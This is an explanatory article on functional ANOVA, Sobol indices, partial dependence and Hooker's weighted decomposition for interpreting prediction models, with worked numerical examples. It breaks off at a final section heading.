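# Functional ANOVA and additive models with pairwise interactions: splitting a complex model into parts that can be read

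## Background: prediction models, additive models and interactions

Functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance") is a way of writing a function of many inputs as a sum of simpler functions: a constant, one curve for each input, one surface for each pair of inputs, and further terms for larger groups. In the 2000s, the statistician Giles Hooker adapted it to machine learning models. A generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M, is a prediction model that contains only the constant, the curves and some of the surfaces, so a person can inspect every part of it. Both methods address the problem that many models that predict well from tables of data are too large for anyone to follow. People who use such models in medicine or lending often want to check what a model has learned before relying on it.

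### Prediction models and black boxes

A prediction model is built from a table in which each row describes one case, such as a patient. Most columns hold inputs, such as age or blood pressure, and one holds the output, such as whether the patient survived. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001) describes the task as using a training sample, meaning rows with known outputs, to estimate a function F(x) that minimizes the expected loss over all possible cases. The loss is a penalty for a wrong prediction, such as the squared difference between prediction and truth. Very flexible functions can match the training rows almost perfectly, noise included, but predict new rows badly and so have a high expected loss. Analysts call this overfitting and detect it with a test set, which the fitting procedure never uses.

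In linear regression, F is a weighted sum of the inputs, and a reader can understand the whole model from its weights. A decision tree is also easy to follow, because it sorts cases by a series of yes/no questions (is the patient over 65?) and gives one prediction for each final group, or leaf. A random forest combines the predictions of many such trees, each grown on a slightly altered version of the data. Boosted trees add up the predictions of hundreds of small trees, and a neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear steps. These last three are the usual examples of a black box. Anyone who has the model can compute a prediction, but nobody can tell from thousands of splits or weights how a given input affects the result.

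Breiman (2001), who developed random forests, measured how much more accurate they were than single trees. On a letter-recognition data set with 26 classes, a single tree misclassified 12.4 percent of the test cases and a forest 3.4 percent. The difference was much smaller on a diabetes data set, at 25.3 against 24.2 percent. He graded forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability, and concluded that accuracy generally requires more complex methods. His figures suggest that the accuracy gained from added complexity varies a good deal between data sets.

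### Additive functions and interactions

A function is additive if it is a sum of functions that each take one input. Suppose a model predicts systolic blood pressure, in millimetres of mercury, from a patient's age and whether the patient takes a certain drug.

| | Age 40 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 130 | 150 |
| Drug, if the effects are additive | 120 | 140 |
| Drug, if drug and age interact | 125 | 135 |

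In the additive case, the drug lowers the prediction by 10 at either age, so one number for the drug and one for each age are enough to describe all four predictions. In the other case, the drug lowers the prediction by 5 at age 40 and by 15 at age 70. Because the drug's effect now depends on age, no sum of an age term and a drug term can reproduce the four predictions. With the four groups weighted equally, the best such sum gives the drug an effect of −10 at both ages and differs from each prediction by 2.5. These four differences, two positive and two negative, are the interaction, which is what the two inputs together add beyond their separate effects.

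Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, give a general definition in which two inputs interact in F if the effect on F of changing one depends on the value of the other. If they do not interact, F is the sum of two functions, each of which leaves out one of the pair. Similarly, three inputs interact jointly if F cannot be written as a sum of three functions that each leave out one of them. Drug, age and sex would interact jointly, for example, if the drug's extra benefit at age 70 appeared in women but not in men.

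Whether two inputs interact also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a drug halves the risk of a stroke at every age, from 2 to 1 percent at age 40 and from 20 to 10 percent at age 70. In percentage points, the benefit is ten times larger for the older patient, so the drug and age interact. On a logarithmic scale, the benefit is the same at every age, so they don't. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if both inputs are causes of the outcome, the effect of one will always vary with the other on at least one of the additive and multiplicative scales. A claim that a model has no interactions is therefore incomplete without the scale on which the model adds its terms.

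### Generalised additive models

Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, kept the sum of linear regression but replaced each straight line with a smooth curve whose shape comes from the data. They treated the subject at book length in 1990. The generalised additive model, or GAM, has the formula

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

where E[y] is the expected output, β₀ is a constant, and each fᵢ is a curve that averages zero over the data. The link function g converts the expected output to the scale on which the terms add. For an output such as blood pressure, g usually leaves the number as it is. For a yes/no outcome, E[y] is a probability p, and a plain sum of curves could come out below 0 or above 1. The usual link is then the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value: a probability of 0.5 corresponds to 0, 0.8 to about 1.4,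 and 0.2 to about −1.4.

Hastie and Tibshirani used one curve per input because estimating the output without a fixed formula means averaging over similar cases, and with many inputs almost no cases are similar in all of them. Fitting a curve in a single input requires only cases with similar values of that input. They fitted the curves by backfitting. For each input in turn, this procedure subtracts all the other curves from the output and smooths what remains against that input. It repeats the cycle until the fit stops improving.

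One of Hastie and Tibshirani's examples shows how to read such a curve. The data cover 306 patients who had surgery for breast cancer at a Chicago hospital between 1958 and 1970. The model predicts five-year survival from age, year of operation and the number of lymph nodes in the armpit that contained cancer. The height of the node curve at a given count is what that count adds to or subtracts from the log-odds of survival. A drop of 1 between two counts multiplies the odds by about 0.37, whatever the patient's age. That lowers an 80 percent chance of survival to about 60 percent, but a 99 percent chance only to about 97 percent. Hastie and Tibshirani found that the node curve closely followed a logarithm, so the first few affected nodes matter far more than the same number added later.

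With straight lines for all three inputs, the model accounted for 7 percent of the deviance, a measure of misfit for yes/no outcomes. With curves it accounted for 13 percent, and without the nodes only 2 percent. Other statisticians had earlier built a model by hand that reached 15 percent. It included the product of age and year of operation, an interaction that a GAM leaves out. These figures measure fit to the same 306 patients rather than accuracy on new ones, so the difference between 13 and 15 percent should not carry much weight.

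### Gradient boosting

Friedman introduced gradient boosting, which builds a model from small decision trees in sequence. The procedure starts from a constant, such as the average output. It fits a small tree to the residuals, which are the differences between the actual outputs and the current model's predictions. It then multiplies the tree's predictions by a learning rate, often 0.1 or less, and adds them to the model. It repeats these steps hundreds of times, and the analyst uses held-back rows to decide when to stop. The trees fit residuals when the loss is squared error. For other losses, they fit the negative gradient of the loss, the direction of change in the predictions that reduces the loss fastest, which gives the method its name.

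The size of the trees limits the interactions in the model. A tree with J leaves has J − 1 splits, so it can involve at most J − 1 inputs, and adding trees together cannot create an interaction among more inputs than the largest tree contains. Two-leaf trees therefore produce an additive model, and three-leaf trees produce single-input effects and pairs. Friedman used this to see how much interactions mattered in a table of 13,317 garnets, where the task was to predict titanium content from eleven other properties. As a fraction of the error from always predicting the median, the average absolute error of one version of his method was 0.57 with two leaves, 0.46 with three, and 0.43 with six or more. Allowing pairs gave most of the improvement over the additive model.

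Small trees did less well on his artificial data. Across 100 randomly generated functions, two-leaf trees had errors on average 23.2 percent above those of the best tree size for each function, three-leaf trees 16.4 percent and six-leaf trees 2.4 percent. But he had built those functions from terms that involve three to four inputs on average, so the result shows how tree size affects error when higher-order interactions are present, not how often they are present in real tables.

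### Partial dependence and correlated inputs

For a finished model of any kind, Friedman proposed a plot that he called partial dependence. To find the partial dependence on age at 70, one sets age to 70 in every row of the table, leaves the other inputs as they are, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for each age gives a curve:

PDⱼ(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ F(row i, with input j set to x)

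Varying two inputs at once gives a surface of predictions. On the garnet model's surface for gallium and zirconium, predicted titanium barely changed with either element when the other was at its lowest value, but changed more strongly with it as the other increased.

Averaging only over the patients who really are 70 can mix the effects of other variables into the curve for age. If these patients also have higher blood pressure than younger ones, for example, the curve will include part of the effect of blood pressure. Partial dependence avoids this, and when age enters the model additively, it recovers the age curve exactly, up to a constant.

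A drawback of partial dependence is that it treats the inputs as if they were independent. Inputs in real tables are often correlated, as height and weight are. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, illustrates the problem with 200 points scattered tightly around the line x₂ = x₁. Computing the partial dependence at x₁ = 0.3 means averaging predictions over the whole range of x₂, although every real case with x₁ near 0.3 also has x₂ near 0.3. Most of the average therefore comes from regions without data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. Methods of this type evaluate it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

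A flexible model's predictions for such queries can be close to arbitrary. Hooker and Mentch simulated 2,000 rows from a known linear formula with ten inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. They then measured each input's importance by shuffling its column and recording how much the error grew, which creates the same kind of artificial rows. Random forests and neural networks ranked the two correlated inputs above three others with identical coefficients, and frequently above one whose coefficient was 20 percent larger. Both kinds of model ranked the inputs correctly when all of them were independent. Linear regression ranked them correctly in both settings, but the true formula was linear, which gave it an advantage. The forests went wrong because a tree has no cases in the empty corners of the data, so it fills each corner with averages from whichever populated region its splits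 connect to it. An ordinary test set doesn't reveal this problem because it lacks the same combinations of inputs.

Shuffling only among rows with similar values of the correlated input avoids much of the extrapolation. However, *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that this can substantially understate the importance of the shuffled input, because the correlated input still carries most of the same information.

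Correlation also causes problems for models that people can read. Hastie and Tibshirani noted that even when the best additive fit is unique as a sum, its individual curves need not be, because the same effect can be split among dependent inputs in more than one way. Friedman and Popescu described a related problem with interactions. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, a model can represent the curve x₁² almost as well with the product x₁x₂. A model that uses the product will predict accurately but contain an interaction absent from the process that generated the data.

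### Measures of error

Studies of these models mostly report one of four measures, computed on test rows.

| Measure | Definition | Model that ignores the inputs | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | Square root of the average squared difference between prediction and output, in the units of the output | Standard deviation of the output | 0 |
| R² | 1 minus the ratio of the squared errors to those of always predicting the mean | About 0 | 1 |
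| Error rate | Share of cases that the model puts in the wrong class | Share of cases outside the commonest class | 0 |
| AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case | 0.5 | 1 |

The error rate can mislead when one outcome is rare. If 5 percent of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is wrong only 5 percent of the time, but its AUC is 0.5 because it does not distinguish between patients. However, the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUC and still give probabilities that are far too high or too low.

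### Two routes to a readable model

Friedman's 2001 paper contains early forms of the two approaches to reading a complicated model. The first is to train whatever model predicts best and then split the fitted function into parts. Partial dependence does this roughly, while functional ANOVA adds orthogonality conditions that make the split unique. The plots show only some of the model, because they leave out interactions among three or more inputs, which still affect the predictions. The second approach is to fit a model that is already split into parts, such as a GAM, boosted two-leaf trees, or a GA2M, which adds selected pairwise interactions. The plots then show the entire model, and any accuracy lost by leaving out larger interactions can be measured as an increase in test error. The mathematics of the first approach is much older than that of the second. Wassily Hoeffding published it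 in 1948 for independent inputs.

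## The decomposition for independent inputs, 1948 to 2001

### From field experiments to functions

The analysis of variance began in agriculture. In 1923, the statisticians R. A. Fisher and W. A. Mackenzie published a study of how potato varieties respond to manure. They divided the variation in yield among the manures, the varieties and the combinations of the two. *Sampling to understand high dimensional functions* (Owen, 2012) illustrates the method with invented yields in kilograms. In the table below, the number in brackets after each yield is the interaction.

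| | Variety 1 | Variety 2 | Variety 3 | Variety 4 | Manure effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manure 1 | 109.0 (0.1) | 110.9 (−4.5) | 94.2 (1.8) | 125.9 (2.6) | −13.0 |
| Manure 2 | 104.9 (−10.6) | 113.4 (−8.6) | 110.1 (11.1) | 138.0 (8.1) | −6.4 |
| Manure 3 | 151.8 (10.5) | 160.9 (13.1) | 111.9 (−12.9) | 145.0 (−10.7) | 19.4 |
| Variety effect | −1.1 | 5.4 | −17.6 | 13.3 | Mean: 123.0 |

The effect of a manure is the mean of its row minus the overall mean of 123.0, and the effect of a variety is the mean of its column minus 123.0. For variety 3 with manure 3, the overall mean and the two effects add up to 124.8. The yield was 111.9, so the interaction is −12.9. With variety 2, manure 3 produces 50 kilograms more than manure 1, but with variety 3 it produces only about 18 more. The variance of the twelve yields is 405.4, which is exactly the sum of 195.4 from the manures, 129.3 from the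 varieties and 80.7 from the interactions.

Hoeffding extended the method from finite tables to functions of any number of independent inputs. He was studying statistics that average a function over all selections of m observations from a sample, such as Gini's mean difference, the average gap between two observations. In *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948), he proved that these averages approach a normal distribution as the sample grows, provided that the averaged function has a finite mean square. The decomposition helps to explain this result. The main effects form a sum of independent terms, one per observation, so the central limit theorem applies to them, and the interactions shrink faster than the main effects as the sample grows.

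The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol′ arrived at the same decomposition through numerical integration and published it in a book in 1969. He expanded the function in a fixed set of step functions (Haar functions) and grouped the terms by the inputs they involved. Owen (2012) writes in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* that "where Hoeffding has an analysis, Sobol' has a synthesis". In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, Sobol′ (1990) added an algorithm that uses random sampling to measure how strongly any group of inputs affects the output. The paper appeared in English in 1993.

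### The components

Let F be a function of d inputs that vary independently of one another. The decomposition is

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼₖ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) + …

with one component for every subset of the inputs. The constant f₀ belongs to the empty set. There are d main effects, one pairwise interaction for each pair, and so on up to a single component that involves all d inputs. A set of d inputs has 2ᵈ subsets, so there are 2ᵈ components.

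Each component comes from averaging and then subtracting. The constant is the average of F over all inputs. For the main effect of x₁, one holds x₁ fixed, averages F over the other inputs, and subtracts f₀. For the interaction of x₁ and x₂, one holds both fixed, averages over the rest, and subtracts f₀, f₁ and f₂. In general, for a set u of inputs,

fᵤ(xᵤ) = E[F(x) | xᵤ] − Σ fᵥ(xᵥ)

where E[F(x) | xᵤ] is the average of F with the inputs in u held fixed, and the sum runs over all strict subsets v of u, including the empty set.

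Substituting the lower-order components into this formula leaves an expression that contains only averages. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, write it as

fᵤ(xᵤ) = Σ (−1)^(|u| − |v|) E[F(x) | xᵥ]

where |u| is the number of inputs in u, and the sum now includes u itself. For two inputs this gives

f₁₂ = E[F | x₁, x₂] − E[F | x₁] − E[F | x₂] + E[F]

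Mathematicians call this pattern of signs inclusion-exclusion. Both averages contain the constant, so subtracting them removes it twice instead of once, and the last term adds it back.

### Why the variances add up

Apart from the constant, every component averages to zero over each of its own inputs, whatever the values of the others. In the formula for f₁₂, averaging over x₁ turns E[F | x₁, x₂] into E[F | x₂] and E[F | x₁] into E[F], so the four terms cancel. This requires independence, which means that x₁ has the same distribution at every value of x₂, so one average over x₁ is correct for all of them. The distribution of height changes with weight, so if these are the inputs, the terms generally don't cancel.

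It follows that any two different components are uncorrelated. *On the separability of multivariate functions* (2013) gives a short proof. At least one input belongs to only one of the two components, and the proof averages their product over that input first. The component without that input acts as a constant factor and the other averages to zero, so the product also averages to zero.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariances. Here all the covariances are zero, so

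Var(F) = Σ Var(fᵤ)

over all non-empty sets u. The potato yields obey the same rule because every manure occurs exactly once with every variety, which makes the two factors independent within the table.

### A worked example

Suppose F(x) = x₁x₂, where both inputs are independent and uniform on [0, 1], meaning that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Each input averages 1/2, so the constant is 1/4. Fixing x₁ and averaging over x₂ gives x₁/2. Subtracting the constant leaves a main effect of (x₁ − 1/2)/2, and x₂ has a main effect of the same form. The interaction is what remains:

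x₁x₂ − x₁/2 − x₂/2 + 1/4 = (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2)

A uniform input on [0, 1] has variance 1/12. Halving the input divides its variance by four, so each main effect has variance 1/48, or 3/144. The interaction is a product of two independent factors with mean zero, so its variance is 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144.

| Component | Formula | Value at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | Value at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | Variance | Share of variance |
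|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Main effect of x₁ | (x₁ − 1/2)/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/144 | 3/7 |
| Main effect of x₂ | (x₂ − 1/2)/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 3/144 | 3/7 |
| Interaction | (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2) | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/144 | 1/7 |
| Sum | x₁x₂ | 1 | 0 | 7/144 | 1 |

The main effects account for 6/7 of the variance here, even though a product is the textbook example of an interaction. Raising x₁ raises the product by an amount that depends on x₂, and the main effect of x₁ captures the average of that amount over x₂. The interaction contains only the departures from the average. It is positive where both inputs are above 1/2 or both are below, and negative where one is above and the other below.

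The shares depend on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the formula. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, consider the same product when each input is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The output then averages zero at either value of x₁ and at either value of x₂, so both main effects vanish and the interaction accounts for all the variance. An analyst who observed only x₁ and the output would find no relationship between them.

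The result also depends on the decision to average. Another decomposition, which Mase and colleagues trace back at least to Sobol′'s 1969 book, instead fixes the remaining inputs at a chosen reference point. With the reference point (0, 0), the product of two uniform inputs has no main effects, because setting either input to 0 makes the output 0. With (1, 1), it has main effects x₁ − 1 and x₂ − 1. Both versions add up to x₁x₂, but in this type of decomposition the variances of the components generally do not add up to the variance of the output.

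### The same function on a logarithmic scale

Taking the logarithm of the output removes the interaction, as it did for the stroke risks in the background section, because log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂. For a uniform input, log x has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1. The constant is therefore −2, and the main effects are log x₁ + 1 and log x₂ + 1. Each main effect accounts for half of the total variance of 2.

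Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, discuss why taking the logarithm of x₁x₂ removes the interaction, which seems odd because the logarithm preserves the order of the outputs. They define an interaction as the variance that lower-order components can't explain. Since log(x₁x₂) equals log x₁ + log x₂, the main effects explain all of its variance and it has no interaction.

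The link function sets the scale on which a GAM adds its terms. A GAM with a logarithmic link can therefore represent x₁x₂ exactly, while one that adds its terms on the original scale cannot explain 1/7 of the variance.

Some interactions remain after any such change. When the inputs are −1 or 1, raising x₁ increases the product if x₂ is 1 and decreases it if x₂ is −1. A transformation that preserves the order of the outputs also preserves this reversal, which an additive function cannot have. With inputs between 0 and 1, a higher x₁ never lowers the product, and the logarithm can remove the interaction.

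### Sobol′ indices and mean dimension

A component's Sobol′ index is its share of the variance. For the product of two uniform inputs, the indices are 3/7 for each main effect and 1/7 for the interaction. An input's total index is the sum of the indices of all components that involve it, which is 3/7 + 1/7 = 4/7 for each input here. The two totals sum to more than 1 because the interaction is counted in full for both inputs. Shapley values would divide it equally, giving each input 1/2.

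Computing every component to find these shares would be slow. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, Sobol′ (2001) considered his main breakthrough to be an algorithm that estimates the indices directly from values of F. One such method estimates the total index of x₁ by evaluating F at a random point, drawing a new value for x₁ alone, and evaluating F again. Half the average squared change in F, divided by the variance of F, is the total index. In the product, the change is x₂ times the difference between two independent values of x₁. Half its average square is 1/12 × 1/3 = 4/144, and dividing by 7/144 gives 4/7 as before.

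An input with a small total index can be replaced by a constant with little error. Sobol′ proved that, for a constant picked at random from the input's range, the squared error as a fraction of the variance of F has at least an even chance of being less than three times the total index. A small main effect is not enough to justify the replacement, because an input with no main effect can still affect the output through interactions.

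The mean dimension summarises the decomposition in one number, the average order of the components weighted by their shares of the variance. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) describes its range, from 1 for an additive function to d for a function that consists only of an interaction among all d inputs. For the product of two uniform inputs, it is 1 × 6/7 + 2 × 1/7 = 8/7. This equals the sum of the two total indices, because a component of order k contributes to the total indices of k inputs. An analyst can therefore calculate the mean dimension from d total indices, without estimating the variances of all 2ᵈ − 1 components.

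### Stopping at pairs

A function of 10 inputs has 1,024 components, and a function of 30 inputs has more than a billion. Keeping only the constant, the main effects and the pairwise interactions reduces these numbers to 56 and 466. *Learning multivariate functions with low-dimensional structures using polynomial bases* (2019) truncates the decomposition in this way so that the number of components grows polynomially with the number of inputs instead of exponentially. Low-order components are also easier to plot. A main effect needs one curve and a pairwise interaction needs one heat map, but a component of three inputs needs a series of heat maps.

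*Mean dimension of radial basis functions* (2023) identifies the constant plus the main effects as the additive function closest to F in mean square. Adding the pairwise components gives the closest sum of functions of one or two inputs, because the omitted components are uncorrelated with every such function. Sobol′ showed that the squared error of a truncated sum, as a fraction of the variance of F, equals the sum of the indices of the omitted components.

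An approximation that omits only a small share of the variance fits well on average, but individual predictions can still be well off. For the product of two uniform inputs, the best additive approximation is x₁/2 + x₂/2 − 1/4, with an R² of 6/7. Its root mean squared error is 1/12, or about 0.08, but it is off by 0.25 at each of the four corners. At (0, 0) it predicts −0.25, although the product is never negative.

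The share of variance due to higher-order terms differs from function to function. Sobol′ cited the chemist Herschel Rabitz's suggestion that low-order interactions often have the main impact in mathematical models, and noted that the indices can be used to check this. In a test function of eight inputs from the same paper, main effects account for about 78 percent of the variance and pairs for about 20 percent. Owen's lectures report similar estimates for a neural network with six inputs, where main effects account for 80 percent of the variance, and main effects and pairs together for 98 percent. They also describe a well-known finance problem with 360 inputs, one version of which was nearly additive.

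Hoyt and Owen studied a neural network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels. Its ten outputs had mean dimensions between 1.35 and 2.0 before the final step that converts them into probabilities. *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (2022) treats the variance shares as probabilities and the mean dimension as the expected order of a component. If the mean dimension is 1.35, components of order three or higher can account for at most 17.5 percent of the variance. If it is 2.0, they can account for up to half, so a low mean dimension does not by itself show that pairwise interactions are enough. These calculations also assume independent inputs, and neighbouring pixels in real images are not independent.

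Products of many inputs are a clear counterexample to the suggestion that low-order terms dominate. Hoyt and Owen give a formula for the mean dimension of any product of independent factors, which is about 2.65 for ten inputs uniform on [0, 1]. In that case, main effects account for only 20 percent of the variance and pairs for 30 percent, so a model that stops at pairs misses half of it.

### Main effects and partial dependence

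In Sobol′'s decomposition, averaging F over every input except xᵢ gives f₀ + fᵢ(xᵢ). Friedman's partial dependence, published in the same year, estimates this average from the rows of a table. If the inputs are independent, the main effect of an input is therefore its partial dependence curve minus the average prediction, apart from sampling error. For the product of two uniform inputs, the partial dependence on x₁ is x₁/2, and subtracting the average, 1/4, gives the main effect.

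For two inputs, the partial dependence surface contains both main effects as well as the interaction. For the function x₁x₂, the surface is x₁x₂ itself, and the main effects account for 6/7 of its variation. Isolating the interaction requires subtracting both partial dependence curves from the surface and adding back the average prediction.

Gao and Zhao call it a major limitation that these methods require independent inputs. When inputs are dependent, the variance includes covariances between components, as in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011).

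## Hooker's decomposition of trained models, 2004 to 2007

Sobol′ developed his methods for mathematical models whose users decide how the inputs vary. Hooker applied the same decomposition to functions that a learning algorithm had fitted to data. Nobody knows in advance which of the 2ᵈ components of such a function matter, so he proposed a way to search for the ones that do in a 2004 paper at the KDD data-mining conference. Inputs in training data are also rarely independent, and in 2007 he published a version of the decomposition that allows for dependent inputs.

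### Scoring an interaction

Plots of one or two inputs do not show whether a trained function F also contains interactions among three or more. Hooker's 2004 method scores every set of inputs by how strongly they interact. The score is the loss from replacing F with the closest function in which those inputs do not interact jointly.

For the pair x₁ and x₂, the replacement must be a sum of two functions, one that leaves out x₁ and one that leaves out x₂. Such a sum cannot contain f₁₂. It cannot contain f₁₂₃ either, or any other component that involves both inputs. If the inputs are independent, all components are uncorrelated, so the closest replacement is F with exactly these components removed. The mean squared error of the replacement is the sum of their variances. For any set u, the score is therefore

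s(u) = Σ Var(fᵥ)

where the sum runs over all sets v that contain u, including u itself. For a single input, this is the input's total index multiplied by the variance of F.

Suppose F(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄, where the four inputs are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Each term averages zero over each of its own inputs, so the three terms are the components. Their variances are 9, 4 and 1.

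| Set of inputs | Components that contain the set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| x₂, x₃ | f₂₃ and f₂₃₄ | 5 |
| x₂, x₄ | f₂₃₄ | 1 |
| x₃, x₄ | f₂₃₄ | 1 |
| x₁ and any other input | None | 0 |
| x₂, x₃, x₄ | f₂₃₄ | 1 |

The pair x₂ and x₄ has a score of 1 even though its own component, f₂₄, is zero. The two inputs still interact, because raising x₂ from −1 to 1 changes F by 2x₃(2 + x₄), which depends on x₄.

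A larger set never has a higher score than a smaller set inside it, because every component that contains the larger set also contains the smaller one. If a pair scores near zero, a search can discard all the larger sets that include it. In the example, the pairs that include x₁ score zero, which rules out three of the four triples and the set of all four inputs, so the search scores seven sets instead of eleven. With ten inputs, discarding a single pair eliminates 255 larger sets. A search based only on the variance of each component could not discard larger sets this way, because f₂₃₄ is nonzero here even though f₂₄ is zero.

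The pair scores also yield a graph, which Hooker called a variable interaction network, with a point for each input and a line between any two inputs that interact. In the example, lines connect x₂, x₃ and x₄ in a triangle, and x₁ has no lines. Three inputs can interact jointly only if all three lines between them are present. The score of the triple is still needed, because a function such as x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₂x₄ gives the same triangle without any component of order three. If the graph splits into groups with no lines between them, F is a sum of one function per group, and an analyst can study each group separately.

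An analyst can estimate the score of a pair without computing any component. The analyst takes a row of the table, draws new values for x₁ and x₂, and computes four predictions: for the original row, with only x₁ replaced, with only x₂ replaced, and with both replaced. Adding the first and last predictions and subtracting the other two cancels every component that does not involve both inputs. The score is the average square of the result, divided by four.

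*mlr Tutorial* (2016), the manual of a machine learning package for the programming language R, describes a function that calculates pairwise components from partial dependence. The partial dependence and component calculations both use the model's predictions at combinations of input values that may never occur together.

### Weight on regions without data

Correlation between inputs is a property of the data, and interaction is a property of the function. Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues point out in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees* that either can occur without the other. But correlation can distort Hooker's interaction score, because the new values of x₁ and x₂ are drawn independently.

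If two normally distributed inputs have a correlation of 0.9, about 35 percent of the points made by drawing each input independently fall outside the ellipse that contains 99 percent of the real cases. With a correlation of 0.5, about 4 percent do. In a standard test dataset of California house prices, the inputs include latitude and longitude. Combining the longitude of San Francisco with the latitude of Los Angeles gives a point in the Pacific Ocean, and the model's house price for that point is included in the average like any other.

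Flexible models can predict almost anything where there are no cases, as simulations by Hooker and Mentch showed, so an interaction can receive a high score because of the model's behaviour there. In the abstract of his 2007 article, Hooker describes this as an "unduly large emphasis" on regions of very low probability.

Sorokina and colleagues avoided the problem in 2008 by training a second model that cannot contain the interaction being tested and comparing its performance with that of an unrestricted model. The comparison uses real cases but requires more training for each interaction. Hooker's solution keeps the original model and changes the decomposition.

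### The weighted decomposition

Hooker's weighted functional ANOVA defines all the components together, as the solution of a least-squares problem. It looks for functions g_u, one for each set u of inputs, that minimise

∫ (Σ g_u(x_u) − F(x))² w(x) dx

where w is a weight function, usually the density of the data. Errors at combinations of values that never occur have a weight of zero and so do not matter.

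This problem alone has many solutions. The component that involves all the inputs can take any form, so for any choice of the other components it can make up the difference and bring the error to zero. Hooker therefore added a condition called hierarchical orthogonality. For every strict subset v of u, and for every function g_v of the inputs in v,

∫ f_u(x_u) g_v(x_v) w(x) dx = 0

For a pair, this means that f₁₂ averages zero and is uncorrelated with every function of x₁ alone and every function of x₂ alone. Any part of f₁₂ that could be predicted from x₁ would have to move to the main effect f₁. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces the condition to 1994 work by the statistician Charles Stone, which Hooker recast as a constrained optimisation problem.

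Hierarchical orthogonality is weaker than the condition for independent inputs, under which any two different components are uncorrelated. SLDS LMU's lecture slides *Additive Decomposition* compare the two. Hierarchical orthogonality still requires f₁₂ to be uncorrelated with f₁ and f₂. But it allows f₁ to be correlated with f₂, and f₁₂ with f₃ or f₂₃, because in each of these pairs neither component's set of inputs contains the other's.

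Checking a component against every possible function of its inputs would be impossible in practice. Hooker proved that the condition is equivalent to a set of simpler ones, which Lengerich and colleagues later used in their own algorithm:

∫ f_u(x_u) w(x) dxᵢ dx₋ᵤ = 0

for every input i in u and all values of the other inputs in u. Here x₋ᵤ stands for the inputs outside u. For a pair, f₁₂ must average zero among the cases with any given value of x₁, and also among the cases with any given value of x₂.

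f₁₂ is uncorrelated with every function of x₁ exactly when it averages zero at each value of x₁. One such function is 1 on a narrow interval and 0 everywhere else, so if f₁₂ is uncorrelated with all of them, it must average zero over the cases in every interval. Conversely, if f₁₂ averages zero at each value of x₁, so does its product with any function of x₁, because that function is constant when x₁ is fixed. When the inputs are independent, x₂ has the same distribution at every value of x₁, and the condition reduces to the one in Hoeffding's decomposition. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) therefore calls Hooker's version a "relaxed vanishing condition".

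The solution is unique only if the inputs are not too strongly dependent on one another, a requirement that later proofs made precise. If x₂ were an exact copy of x₁, the data could not determine whether to assign a shared effect to x₁ or x₂.

### Four groups of patients

The four blood-pressure predictions from the background section can illustrate what the weights do. Suppose older patients are more likely to take the drug.

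| Group | Share of patients | Prediction | Additive part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug, age 40 | 40% | 130 | 131.2 | −1.2 |
| No drug, age 70 | 20% | 150 | 147.6 | 2.4 |
| Drug, age 40 | 10% | 125 | 120.2 | 4.8 |
| Drug, age 70 | 30% | 135 | 136.6 | −1.6 |

The additive part is the constant plus the two main effects. Among patients without the drug, the interaction averages zero because 40 percent times −1.2 and 20 percent times 2.4 cancel. It also averages zero among patients with the drug, among patients aged 40, and among patients aged 70. The additive part differs most from the prediction in the smallest group and least in the largest.

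In this additive part, the drug lowers blood pressure by 11 at either age. Partial dependence gives 10, the plain average of the drug's effects at age 40 (5) and age 70 (15), because half of the patients are 40 and half are 70. The average prediction is 132.5 for patients on the drug and 136.7 for the others, but this difference of only 4.2 is misleading because the patients on the drug are older on average. The weighted decomposition corrects for age, but it gives more weight to an age at which both treatments are common. Among the 70-year-olds, 30 take the drug and 20 don't, while among the 40-year-olds, 10 do and 40 don't, so the effect at age 70 gets more weight.

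If fewer and fewer 40-year-olds take the drug, the additive part approaches an exact fit to the other three groups. The interaction concentrates in the nearly empty group, where it has almost no weight. The drug's effect approaches −15, which is its effect at age 70, the only age at which patients with and without the drug can still be compared. The model's prediction for 40-year-olds on the drug eventually has no influence on the main effects. In the partial dependence calculation, it would still have as much influence as the prediction for 70-year-olds on the drug.

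### A product of correlated inputs

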